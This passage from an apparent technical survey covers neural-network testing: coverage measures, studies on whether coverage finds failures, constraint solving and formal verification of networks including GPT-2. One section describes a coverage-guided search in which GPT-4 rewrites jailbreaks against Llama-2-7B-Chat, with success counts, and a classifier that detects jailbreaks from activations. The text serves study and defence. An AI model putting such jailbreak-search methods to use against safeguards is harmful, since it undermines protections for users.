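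Features are also a less stable unit than lines of code, because a program has one source text, while researchers can train many feature dictionaries for the same model. They choose the number of features, and a larger dictionary may split one feature for legal text into separate ones for contracts, statutes and court rulings. Training also starts from random weights, so two dictionaries of the same size can divide the same activations differently. The same prompts could then cover 80% of one dictionary and 60% of another for the same model. Li and colleagues found features that carried over between the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families of models, which suggests that some task-relevant concepts do not depend on a single dictionary, though this is weaker evidence for narrow or unusual concepts.

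A feature can also fail to activate when its concept is present. Suppose that "legal text" and "contract" correspond to perpendicular directions of length 1, and that a contract contains both with strength 1. Two separate features represent it at a total strength of 2, while a single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty on total strength therefore favours a dictionary in which the contract feature absorbs the general one, and "legal text" fails to activate on contracts. Legal text would then count as untested even after a thousand contracts. This can happen in autoencoder designs that train the encoder and decoder separately.

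The most serious problem in a search for rare failures is that a dictionary may have no feature for a rare concept. Training minimises average error, and leaving out a concept that appears once in ten million tokens barely increases that average. A concept without a feature is missing from both the numerator and the denominator of feature coverage, so a set of prompts could reach 100% coverage without testing the concept that triggers a failure.

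## Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Researchers have claimed that test sets with higher neural network coverage are more diverse, that they reveal more faults, and that a search finds more failures if it keeps the inputs that raise coverage. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a measure could track diversity well and still not help a search.

The size of the test set can make coverage look more useful than it is. In the two-neuron network, 100 random tests have a 40% chance of including a failure, and 1,000 have a 99% chance. The larger set will usually have higher coverage too, on any measure that can't fall as tests are added. Coverage and failures would therefore rise together across sets of different sizes even if coverage carried no information about failures, so a fair study compares sets of the same size.

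### Code coverage and software bugs

This question arose first in software testing. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) generated 31,000 test suites for five programs and counted how many deliberately inserted faults each suite detected. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and the number of faults detected was only low to moderate. Stricter forms of coverage predicted that number no better than simple ones.

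The evidence that higher coverage finds more failures is stronger for fuzzing. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours. The amount of code a fuzzer covered correlated very strongly with the number of bugs it found. But the fuzzers' rankings by coverage and by bugs found did not agree strongly, so the fuzzer with the highest coverage was not always the best at finding bugs.

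A test cannot reveal a fault in code it never executes, so low code coverage is a clear warning that the tests may miss faults. Low neuron coverage is a weaker warning, because a network normally computes every neuron for every input, including neurons that stay below the threshold. High neuron coverage is not reassuring either, as the two-neuron network showed.

### Image classifiers

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, made coverage part of the search and measured what happened to the failures. They started from standard adversarial attacks, which look for a small change δ to an image x that makes a network h give a wrong answer. To one of these attacks they added a third term:

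minimise α · L(h(x + δ), y) + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σₗ div(outₗ(x + δ), U)

The first term falls as the network's prediction moves away from the correct label y, and the second keeps the change small. The third measures how far each layer's activations are from a uniform distribution U. Raising λ pushes the attack to activate more neurons.

Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, so differences in size could not affect the results. With eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, they obtained 64 correlations between neuron coverage and attack success. Only two were strong and positive, 33 were negative, and more than half were weak, whether positive or negative. Average attack success fell from 65% with λ, the weight on coverage, at zero to 35% at its highest setting. Some of that fall is built into the method, because adding a second objective limits how well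 an optimiser can meet the first, but the same limit applies to any gradient search that rewards coverage. DeepXplore also found fewer disagreements between networks when its objective included coverage.

One of their experiments shows how a search can raise coverage without producing more varied results. It began with 300 correctly classified images of handwritten digits, 30 of each digit. Images of 8 had the highest coverage on average. After the attack had raised coverage by about 40%, the network classified 45% of the images as 8. Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined the output of DeepXplore and of DeepTest, a similar tool for driving networks. Many road scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels. The researchers warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they do not call it useless.

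Earlier studies had nonetheless reported that coverage-guided tools found many faults. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. When a coverage measure divides the space of activations finely, adversarial examples turn up throughout that space, while natural images are very sparse in it. An adversarial search will then find failures almost anywhere, and coverage is credited with failures that the search itself produced. This explanation came from preliminary work, but the results for DeepXplore fit it.

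Other studies of image classifiers also cast doubt on coverage, including *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) and a follow-up, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), found that higher coverage did not always go with a better model.

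Adversarial images are unusual inputs, so coverage might still predict ordinary mistakes. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tested this on natural images. They grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault, so that fifty versions of the same mistake counted once. They then compared coverage with several measures of diversity. The most successful was geometric diversity:

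G(S) = det(V · Vᵀ)

Each row of V lists the features that a separate, ready-made network extracts from one image in the set S. The diversity G is the squared volume that these rows span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. If the second image has features (0.8, 0.6) instead, the diversity falls to 0.36. Two identical images have a diversity of 0.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that, across four datasets and five networks, geometric diversity correlated positively with the number of faults. Coverage correlated with neither faults nor diversity. Geometric diversity can be calculated without running the network under test, so in this comparison a measure of the images predicted faults better than the network's own activations did. The study did not test whether either measure improves a search.

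### The dispute over NLC

These results might only mean that the early measures were poor. Yuan and colleagues designed NLC, which sums the variances and covariances of the neurons in each layer, to correct the faults of those measures. Only NLC met all eight of their requirements for a good measure, and it outperformed the others in their experiments.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion. Their main objection is that the result depends on the order of the tests, because NLC accepts only updates that raise it. Two of the five researchers helped devise surprise coverage, a rival measure, but the objection is easy to check by hand.

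The order of the tests can change the NLC score. Suppose four tests give a neuron the outputs +10, −10, +5 and −5. If +10 and −10 come first, the variance is 100 and the score stays there, because adding the other two tests would lower the variance. If +5 and −5 come first, the score rises from 25 to 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found that the lowest NLC score was up to 10.42% below the highest on ImageNet, and up to 4.22% below it on CIFAR-10, a collection of smaller images.

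Like the TensorFuzz measure, NLC has no maximum. In the networks that the reviewers examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, which left the other layers almost no influence. And very different relationships between neurons can produce the same score, as in these two covariance matrices:

```
4  1  0        4  0  2
1  4  1        0  4  0
0  1  4        2  0  4
```

In the left-hand matrix, the first neuron varies with the second and the second with the third. In the right-hand matrix, the first varies with the third, and the second varies with neither. The entries in each matrix add up to 16. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant, which is 56 for the left-hand matrix and 48 for the right-hand one. Like geometric diversity, the determinant measures a volume. It would be awkward to use for a language model, because it stays at zero until the tests outnumber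 the neurons in a layer. A layer with 4,096 neurons would need at least 4,097 tests for a nonzero score.

The reviewers also dispute how Yuan and colleagues judged the measures. As with the film reviews, Yuan and colleagues assumed in advance that 10,000 real images are more diverse than 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images, which are more diverse than 10,000 such copies. Kim and colleagues reply that a network may process noisy copies as new inputs. They built sets of noisy copies and compared the average distribution of activations in each with that of the full set. Copies of 100 random images diverged from the full set by only 0.00006, while copies of 100 images from a single cluster diverged by 0.011.

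This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because a random sample of 100 images will roughly match the average of 10,000 even if it leaves out rare cases. The counterexample shows that the order depends on how one defines diversity, but it doesn't show that noisy copies test a network as well as real images do.

The objection about faults is more serious. Yuan and colleagues expected a set of adversarial images to have higher coverage than the ordinary test set, because adversarial images reveal more faults. But a single test that crashes a program usually covers less code than a full suite that passes, so coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties. Yuan and colleagues also ranked the ordinary test set above adversarially altered images that the network still classified the same way. To check this, Kim and colleagues created 101 faulty versions of a network. The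 ordinary images exposed 44 and the altered images exposed 46. This gives no reason to think the altered images are worse, though the difference is too small to show that they are better.

Kim and colleagues accept that one experiment in the earlier evaluation, which used coverage to guide the mutation of inputs, was properly designed. They agree that NLC could be useful for guiding a test generator, except that its value tends to fall as tests are added. Guiding a search only requires checking whether a new input adds coverage, so the metric doesn't need a maximum score.

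### Measuring coverage in a language model

Language models are too large for many of these measures. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal states for 8,000 prompts, or about 650 megabytes per prompt. They estimate that these prompts amounted to 0.0002% of the training data, so they excluded the section, boundary and surprise measures, which all depend on that data. They also excluded path and causal coverage, designed for small networks. They kept neuron coverage, the two top-k measures, the TensorFuzz rule and NLC, and they calculated NLC without any training data.

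Zhou and colleagues applied these five measures to four models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. They began with 1,500 ordinary prompts, then added either 500 paraphrases of ordinary prompts or 500 jailbreaks. A good measure should rise little for the paraphrases and a lot for the jailbreaks. Neuron coverage in the attention blocks rose by an average of 3.16% for the paraphrases and 15.23% for the jailbreaks. In the feed-forward blocks, the jailbreaks raised it by only 2.96%.

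Counting top-k patterns failed this test, as it had on large image classifiers. In the attention blocks, nearly every prompt produced a new pattern, so 500 paraphrases raised the count by about a third. Zhou and colleagues judged neuron coverage and top-k coverage the most reliable of the five. Both worked best at the last token of the prompt. The contrast between jailbreaks and paraphrases generally weakened as the models generated more tokens, so a tester could measure coverage after prefill.

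### Recognising jailbreaks and finding new ones

Zhou and colleagues also used activations to detect jailbreaks. They counted the active neurons in every attention block for each of 2,500 ordinary prompts and 2,500 jailbreaks, then trained a small classifier on these counts. Its average accuracy was 93.61% across three models and six sets of prompts. Three of those sets contained jailbreaks from methods for which the classifier had no separate training examples. Accuracy on these three sets ranged from 77% to 100%.

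That is a good result for a detector, but a search for jailbreaks has to pick out the few prompts that work from many that all look like attacks. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 rewritten jailbreaks succeed. A detector that flags 94% of attack-like prompts will flag about 9,400 of them, including about 94 of the successes, so the success rate among the flagged prompts is still 1%.

Jailbreaks raised coverage more than paraphrases did even in the two of the four models that had received no safety training. In Pythia-12B, for example, neuron coverage in the attention blocks rose by 24.07% for jailbreaks and 4.78% for paraphrases. These models had no trained refusals for a jailbreak to defeat, so higher coverage does not by itself show that a jailbreak defeated a refusal. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual templates and instructions may explain part of the difference. If so, harmless questions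 in the same templates might raise coverage just as much. A better test would compare successful jailbreaks with attempts in the same style that the model refused.

Zhou and colleagues ran one direct test of guidance, which they describe as preliminary. They had GPT-4 rewrite five jailbreaks to attack Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each method, GPT-4 wrote ten rewrites per jailbreak in each of five rounds, or 250 prompts. The guided method started each later round from the rewrite that had raised coverage most, while the comparison method started from one picked at random.

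| Round | Successes with coverage guidance | Successes with random choice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 19 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 12 | 2.7 |

It is unclear whether these are counts for each round, which would make the overall success rates 37% and 12%, or running totals, which would make them 13% and 5%. Either way, the guided method found nearly three times as many jailbreaks.

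In the first round, both methods were still rewriting the starting prompts, so coverage had not yet selected anything, but the guided method was already ahead by 6 to 2. This casts doubt on coverage as the explanation. With 50 prompts on each side, chance could easily produce that gap, and an early lead can carry forward because each round rewrites prompts from the one before. Coverage may have helped in the later rounds, but showing this would take many repeated runs from the same first set of rewrites. The comparison also leaves out fuzzers guided by a safety score instead of coverage, which would be a harder comparison than random choice.

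### Errors compared with noise

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) included the control that many earlier studies lacked. It tested language models from BERT (110 million parameters) to Llama-2 (7 billion) on tasks such as classifying news, judging the tone of reviews and translating. An error in these tasks is a wrong label or a poor translation, so the results bear only indirectly on jailbreaks.

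To separate the effect of errors from the effect of adding inputs, Ren and colleagues took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two sets of altered copies. Both sets used similar changes, such as misspellings and replaced words, but only one set changed the model's answers. They added each set to the originals and compared the rise in coverage.

Altered texts that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32 percentage points more than harmless ones. For models of the same type as Llama-2, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 points with the texts that caused errors and 21.6 points with the harmless ones. Many of these small differences were statistically significant, so coverage does respond slightly to errors, but nearly all of the increase came from adding altered text of any kind. A fuzzer that kept every input with new coverage would therefore keep harmless texts almost as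 readily as failures.

The evidence on diversity was better. Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split between two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 combinations of model and measure. The comparison between the two sets of 5,000 is more informative, because they differ only in variety. Ren and colleagues also repeated the comparison between real inputs and noisy copies, which Kim and colleagues dispute, and found the expected order in 26 of 33 combinations. Low thresholds caused several of the exceptions. At a threshold of 0.25, for example, the original texts already covered all of BERT's neurons, so a more diverse set could not score higher.

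This conflicts with Aghababaeyan and colleagues' finding of no correlation for images. But they compared sets of natural images, whereas Ren and colleagues built sets with large, deliberate differences in variety. Coverage may be precise enough to identify a very repetitive test set but not to rank two reasonably varied ones.

Finally, Ren and colleagues tested coverage guidance in a fuzzing loop. They started with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 mutants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided versions added a mutant to the queue if it raised coverage.

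| Rule for keeping a mutant | Adversarial inputs out of 10,000 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 1,589 | not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 s |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 s |
| Any of the three | 2,045 | 265 s |

The combined rule raised the share of adversarial inputs from 15.89% to 20.45%, which is 29% more failures from the same number of inputs. Neuron coverage alone added only 15 failures. The paper's introduction gives the combined rule's increase as 3.35 percentage points, but these results show 4.56.

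Coverage may not account for all of this gain. Random mutation, as Ren and colleagues describe it, altered the original texts, while the guided versions could also alter mutants they had kept earlier. The guided versions' texts could therefore accumulate several changes, and a text with more changes is more likely to receive a different label, sometimes because its meaning has changed. A fairer baseline would keep mutants at random, at the same rate as the guided search.

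If the 265 seconds are added to the ordinary running time, random mutation could use them to test more inputs. At its success rate of 15.89%, it would need about 2,870 more inputs to find the missing 456 failures, or roughly 11 per second. A model as small as BERT can probably process short texts much faster than that on the graphics processors in this study. For translation and summarisation, where the models were larger and the outputs longer, the combined rule took about 7,700 seconds and lowered a standard score of output quality by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for random mutation.

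## Solving for a failing input with constraints

A constraint solver can calculate a failing input from a description of the failure, or prove that none exists, whereas coverage guidance can at best make a search more likely to try a failing input. SAGE used a constraint solver to find inputs that sent Windows programs down new branches. The same method applies to ReLU networks, in which each neuron acts as a branch.

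### One linear problem per activation pattern

Written as code, the two-neuron network has two branches:

```
def network(x1, x2):
    u1 = x1 - x2
    u2 = x1 + x2 - 1
    h1 = u1 if u1 >= 0 else 0
    h2 = u2 if u2 >= 0 else 0
    return h1 + h2      # a failure if above 0.99
```

The code's four paths are the four activation patterns. The network is linear along each path, so the inputs that follow that path and fail are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Linear programming is a standard way to find values that satisfy such a list while minimising some linear quantity, and it is fast even with thousands of unknowns.

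With both neurons on, a failing input must satisfy three conditions:

x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0

x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0

(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) > 0.99

In the last condition x₂ cancels, leaving 2x₁ − 1 > 0.99, or x₁ > 0.995. The input (0.998, 0.5) meets all three conditions. Each neuron outputs 0.498, the sum is 0.996, and the network fails. The other patterns work the same way:

| h₁ | h₂ | Condition for failure | A failing input |
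|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ > 0.995 | (0.998, 0.5) |
| on | off | x₁ − x₂ > 0.99 | (0.995, 0.002) |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ > 1.99 | (0.996, 0.998) |
| off | off | 0 > 0.99 | none exists |

Solving four small problems replaces an average of 199 random tries. The advantage is larger for the two tiny corners where the network also fails, because a random tester would need 40,000 tries on average to hit a particular corner, while the solver finds a rare failure as easily as a common one. The last row also proves that the network cannot fail when both neurons are off, which no number of passing tests could establish.

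DeepCheck, which Gopinath and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies symbolic execution to image classifiers in this way. It translates the network into an ordinary program and follows the path a given image takes. Along that path, every class score is a linear expression in the pixels, and the coefficients show which pixels matter most. In the two-neuron network, the expression 2x₁ − 1 does not contain x₂, so changing x₂ has no effect while both neurons stay on. DeepCheck uses these coefficients to look for one or two pixels that can change the label on their own. Solving for so few pixels keeps the constraints small but misses any failure that requires changing more.

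### How DeepConcolic builds its tests

DeepConcolic, the tool that Sun and colleagues built, solves for coverage and checks for failures afterwards. For neuron coverage, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on every input in the test set, which can start as a single seed, and record each neuron's value before the ReLU.
2. Among the neurons that no test has switched on, choose the one that came closest, along with the test that brought it there. Typical values differ between layers, so the tool rescales them before comparing.
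3. Write a linear program in which all neurons in earlier layers keep the states they had on that test, the chosen neuron switches on, and the new input differs as little as possible from the old one.
4. Solve it. If there is no solution, try another candidate, and give up on the goal when the cost reaches a set limit.
5. Keep the new input only if it lies within a set distance of an image whose correct label is known.
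6. Count it as an adversarial example if the network labels it differently from that image.

Step 3 measures distance as the largest change to any single pixel, which linear inequalities can express. Straight-line distance involves squares, so a linear program cannot use it. DeepConcolic can also measure distance by the number of changed pixels, using a different optimiser in place of the linear program.

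Suppose DeepConcolic starts on the two-neuron network with the seed (0.2, 0.4), which leaves both neurons off. The values before the ReLU are −0.2 and −0.4, so h₁ is closer to switching on, and the nearest input that switches it on is (0.3, 0.3). From there, the nearest input that switches on h₂ is (0.5, 0.5). DeepConcolic counts a neuron at exactly zero as on, so neuron coverage reaches 100% and the search ends. The network has passed all three tests with an output of zero. The solver was exact at every step, but its goal was to increase coverage, so the search could end without finding a failing input.

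In the experiments, DeepConcolic reached 97.6% neuron coverage on a digit classifier, compared with 81% to 83% for DeepXplore. On a network for CIFAR-10 it reached 85.0%, compared with 78% to 83%. DeepXplore finished in seconds, whereas Sun and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours for a run. The share of tests that turned out to be adversarial examples varied widely:

| Coverage goal | Digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
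|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% |
| Boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% |

Neuron coverage had the highest yield for digits, and boundary coverage had the highest for CIFAR-10. When the tool counted changed pixels instead, the yield of neuron coverage fell to 0.53% for digits and rose to 5.59% for CIFAR-10. No coverage goal was therefore reliably better at finding failures, and the experiments did not include a random search for adversarial examples from the same images for comparison. The solver was precise enough that some adversarial examples differed from the original by a single pixel, or by one brightness level out of 255, the smallest change an image file can store.

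Sun and colleagues compared their tool, DeepConcolic, with random testing on a different task, finding pairs of inputs whose small difference is strongly amplified inside the network. For one digit image, a million random pairs gave an amplification of at most 3.23, while DeepConcolic reached 10.38. For this task, DeepConcolic used a step-by-step numerical search with no linear program, so the result is better evidence for optimisation in general than for constraint solving.

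### Proving that no failing input exists

A complete verifier accounts for all patterns, not just the small selection that DeepConcolic examines. The tester gives the verifier a region of inputs and an inequality that describes failure. With enough time, the verifier returns either a failing input or a proof that the region contains none.

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) introduced one of the first such tools, which extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programs. The tool starts by letting some neurons violate the ReLU rule and then repairs the violations one at a time. If it repairs the same neuron repeatedly, it splits the problem into a case with the neuron on and a case with it off. Katz and colleagues tested it on networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 neurons.

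In the same paper, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A failing input is quick to check once someone has it, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. For inputs of 0 and 1, the clause "a or not b or c" corresponds to

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c))

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The term a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero rules out values in between. A network that adds up its clauses reaches the full count only if the inputs solve the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and computer scientists have found no algorithm that is.

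Another approach is to give the whole network to a general solver for mixed-integer problems, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Let u be a neuron's value before the ReLU, known to lie between −p and q, let v be its output, and let s be a switch that is either 0 or 1. Four linear inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ u, v ≤ q · s, v ≤ u + p · (1 − s)

Setting s = 1 forces v = u, and setting s = 0 forces v = 0. The solver then searches over the switches. It can skip more of them if the limits p and q are tight, so the method depends on having tight limits for every neuron.

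The leading tools now concentrate on those bounds. Bound propagation passes a whole region of inputs through the network layer by layer and calculates a range for each neuron. In the two-neuron network, if x₁ is at most 0.9, then u₁ and u₂ both lie between −1 and 0.9, so each neuron outputs at most 0.9 and their sum is at most 1.8. This bound is too loose to rule out a failure at 0.99. It adds two maximums that can't occur together, since h₁ reaches 0.9 only when x₂ is 0 and h₂ only when x₂ is 1.

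A tighter method keeps track of the inputs. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it throughout the range:

ReLU(u) ≤ 0.9 · (u + 1) / 1.9

Adding the two lines cancels x₂ and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.9 · (2x₁ + 1) / 1.9, which is at most 1.33. This is better than 1.8 but still above 0.99, so the verifier starts to split the problem, a procedure called branch and bound:

- If h₁ is off, the sum equals h₂, which is at most 0.9.
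- If h₁ is on and h₂ is off, the sum equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.9.
- If both are on, the sum equals 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 0.8.

All three limits are below 0.99, so no input with x₁ up to 0.9 can make the network fail. Three cases covered all four patterns because the bound settled the first case without splitting h₂. In large networks, the method works only with such savings. Within a small region, most neurons cannot change state, and the verifier needs to split only some of the rest. A network with 300 neurons can have up to 2^300, or about 10^90, patterns. Yet Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Some of these problems originally took days to solve, and attempts at others never finished.

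These methods differ most in what a tester may conclude when they find no failure:

| Method | Conclusion if it finds no failing input |
|---|---|
| Random or gradient search | None; failures may exist elsewhere |
| Linear program for one full pattern | No input with that activation pattern fails |
| DeepConcolic | None about failure, because an unsolvable program rules out only one way of reaching a coverage goal |
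| Bound propagation without splitting | No failure in the region if the bound is below the threshold; otherwise none |
| Complete verifier that finishes | No failure in the region |
| Complete verifier that runs out of time | None |

Even a finished proof may not hold for the deployed network. Most verifiers use exact arithmetic in their proofs, while the deployed network rounds its results, so an input very close to the threshold can fail in practice. Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winning tool gave one such answer.

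### The largest networks verified

In *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021) wrote that testing could handle larger networks than verification could. The annual verification competition shows how far that limit has moved. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and the 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, which suggests that building a strong verifier no longer takes years of specialist programming.

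The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN verified all 18 problems for it. Each problem concerned small changes to one image, sometimes to a single pixel and sometimes to all 150,528 input values. These results show that a verifier can handle a large network when the region of inputs it must check is small.

Transformers are harder to verify. The competition's two vision transformers, which classify images, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, roughly one two-thousandth as many as VGG-16. To make verification feasible, their designers used fewer layers and attention heads and replaced one type of normalisation. With each pixel allowed to change by at most one brightness level, α,β-CROWN verified 123 of 200 problems. The designers had already removed the images that a simple method could verify, so the success rate on ordinary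 images would be higher. A tool called ACT reported success on all 200, but this is weak evidence that its proofs are correct. The designers had also removed nearly all images with a known adversarial example, so the benchmark would rarely expose a false proof. Ladner and colleagues recorded ten incorrect results from ACT on other problems.

The nearest result for a language model is for the smallest version of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model released in 2019. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) bounded how much perturbing a prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input, could affect the model's choice of the next token. For 45 of 50 prompts, they certified that the most likely token stayed ahead of the 19 next most likely ones throughout the perturbation region. Against the full vocabulary of about 50,000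 tokens, they certified 20 of the 50.

This result has two limitations for red teaming. The bounds rely on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated by sampling and then doubled for safety, so the result is not a strict proof, although attacks on 450 combinations of prompt and region size found no counterexample. More importantly, the perturbations were only 3% to 7% as large as the change from replacing a token with its nearest neighbour. No other prompt of the same length lies inside such a region, so certifying that the model is stable around one prompt does not rule out a failure on any other.

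The bounds also weaken as models grow. In the second layer of GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues certified that the most-attended token stayed the same in 47.9% of cases, while attacks failed to change it in 78.1%. In a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the figures were 41.1% and 90.9%, even though the perturbations were smaller. Each prompt took about 45 minutes on the larger model.

### What stops exact methods at language models

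The number of patterns is the most obvious obstacle. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 neurons in its feed-forward blocks. If they were ReLUs, there could be up to 2^36,864 patterns at every token position. Bounds make the count less important in a small region, as ACAS Xu shows, but a red teamer is interested in all prompts. Across all prompts, almost any neuron can be on or off, so the bounds rule out few patterns.

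GPT-2's feed-forward neurons use a smooth function, so no on-off pattern makes them exactly linear. A verifier can enclose the curve between straight lines, but each enclosure adds some error, which widens the range of values the next layer starts from. Attention is also nonlinear, whatever function the feed-forward neurons use, because it multiplies activations together to compute scores and then passes the scores through an exponential function to turn them into weights.

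Zhang and colleagues recover some of the lost precision by building into their bounds the fact that the attention weights one token gives to all the others always add up to 1. Suppose that three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. If each range is considered separately, the first and second weights could tie at 0.5. But if the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second can be at most 0.3, so the first token must receive the most attention. They obtained the GPT-2 results by combining such constraints with a way of tracking how the whole stack of layers responds to a change in the input. Passing the ranges through one layer at a time certified nothing beyond the first layer.

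Prompts consist of tokens, whereas linear programs work with continuous numbers. Requiring the solver to choose one of 50,000 tokens at each of 20 positions would add a million on-off variables. Without that requirement, the solver may return vectors that correspond to no text. This problem arises in the competition's safeNLP benchmark, where a language model converts each sentence into a vector and a network with only 128 hidden neurons classifies it, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. For each sentence, the designers drew a box around the vectors of its paraphrases and asked the tools to verify that every point in the box receives the same label. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems, proving the property in 418 and finding a counterexample in the other 662. A proof covers every paraphrase inside the box, but a counterexample is a point that may not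 correspond to any sentence. The verification also covers only the classifier, not the language model that creates the vectors.

Finally, the solver needs a formula for failure. For an image classifier, "some other class scores higher than the correct one" is a simple inequality. For a language model, an inequality can state that the first token of the response is not "Sorry", but a response can start differently and still refuse. There is no formula for harmfulness itself, and although a judge model could score it, the verifier would then have to analyse the judge together with hundreds of successive runs of the language model.

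### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

Verifiers treat a network as a list of operations and use no knowledge of what those operations achieve together. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithm a network has learned, could provide that knowledge and shorten the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) gives the general form of this approach, called compact proofs. A researcher turns an explanation E into a verifier program V(θ, E), which uses the model's weights θ to calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy. A better explanation gives a higher bound, a shorter calculation, or both.

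Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using one-layer transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. With 64 possible numbers and four in each list, checking every list would take 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. If researchers know that the model works by attending most to the largest number, they can mostly check attention scores instead. Apart from the effects of position, each score depends only on the last number in the list and the number it attends to, so there are 64², or 4,096, scores. The proof must then bound how much the rest of the model could affect the answer.

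Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a model shortens proofs about it. The main obstacle was what they call structureless errors, which are small deviations from the explained algorithm that follow no pattern. A hundred errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total of 1. These errors compound as they pass through the model, and would compound over more steps in a deeper network. The models in the study had no feed-forward blocks or normalisation, and the proofs produced no qualitatively new insights into how the models worked.

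An explanation must also hold for every input the proof covers. Zhang and colleagues examined two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 that earlier work had identified as repeated-token detectors. Under very small perturbations, they certified that one head kept its most-attended token in all 60 test prompts, but they could certify the other head in only one prompt. Failure to certify a head does not prove that its attention moves, but loose bounds probably do not explain much of the difference between the two heads. In a wider test of that layer, the certified share was 70.2%, and attacks showed that it could be at most about 72.7%.

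Sparse autoencoders offer a more general explanation because they describe activations with a short list of features. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a verifier to bound how much the autoencoder's reconstruction can differ from the real activations. For each layer of GPT-2, they built a region around the activations from variants of a sentence, such as ones with synonyms, and bounded the largest error in any coordinate within that region. The error was below 1 in an early layer, but adversarial inputs changed the residual stream by a similar amount. Later layers had larger errors, and attacks also found larger errors there, so loose bounds do not fully explain the increase.

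Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier's bound in the objective reduced the certified error by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 under adversarial changes. The autoencoder may not be the only cause, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

Ladner and Althoff propose verifying a whole language model one block at a time. For each block, the verifier would take a region of possible inputs and calculate a region that contains all the outputs. If every output region fits inside the next block's input region, the separate proofs combine into a proof for the full model. The regions do not yet fit together. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, the region they could verify was about five times too small.

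## Editing activations directly, and whether any prompt reaches the same state

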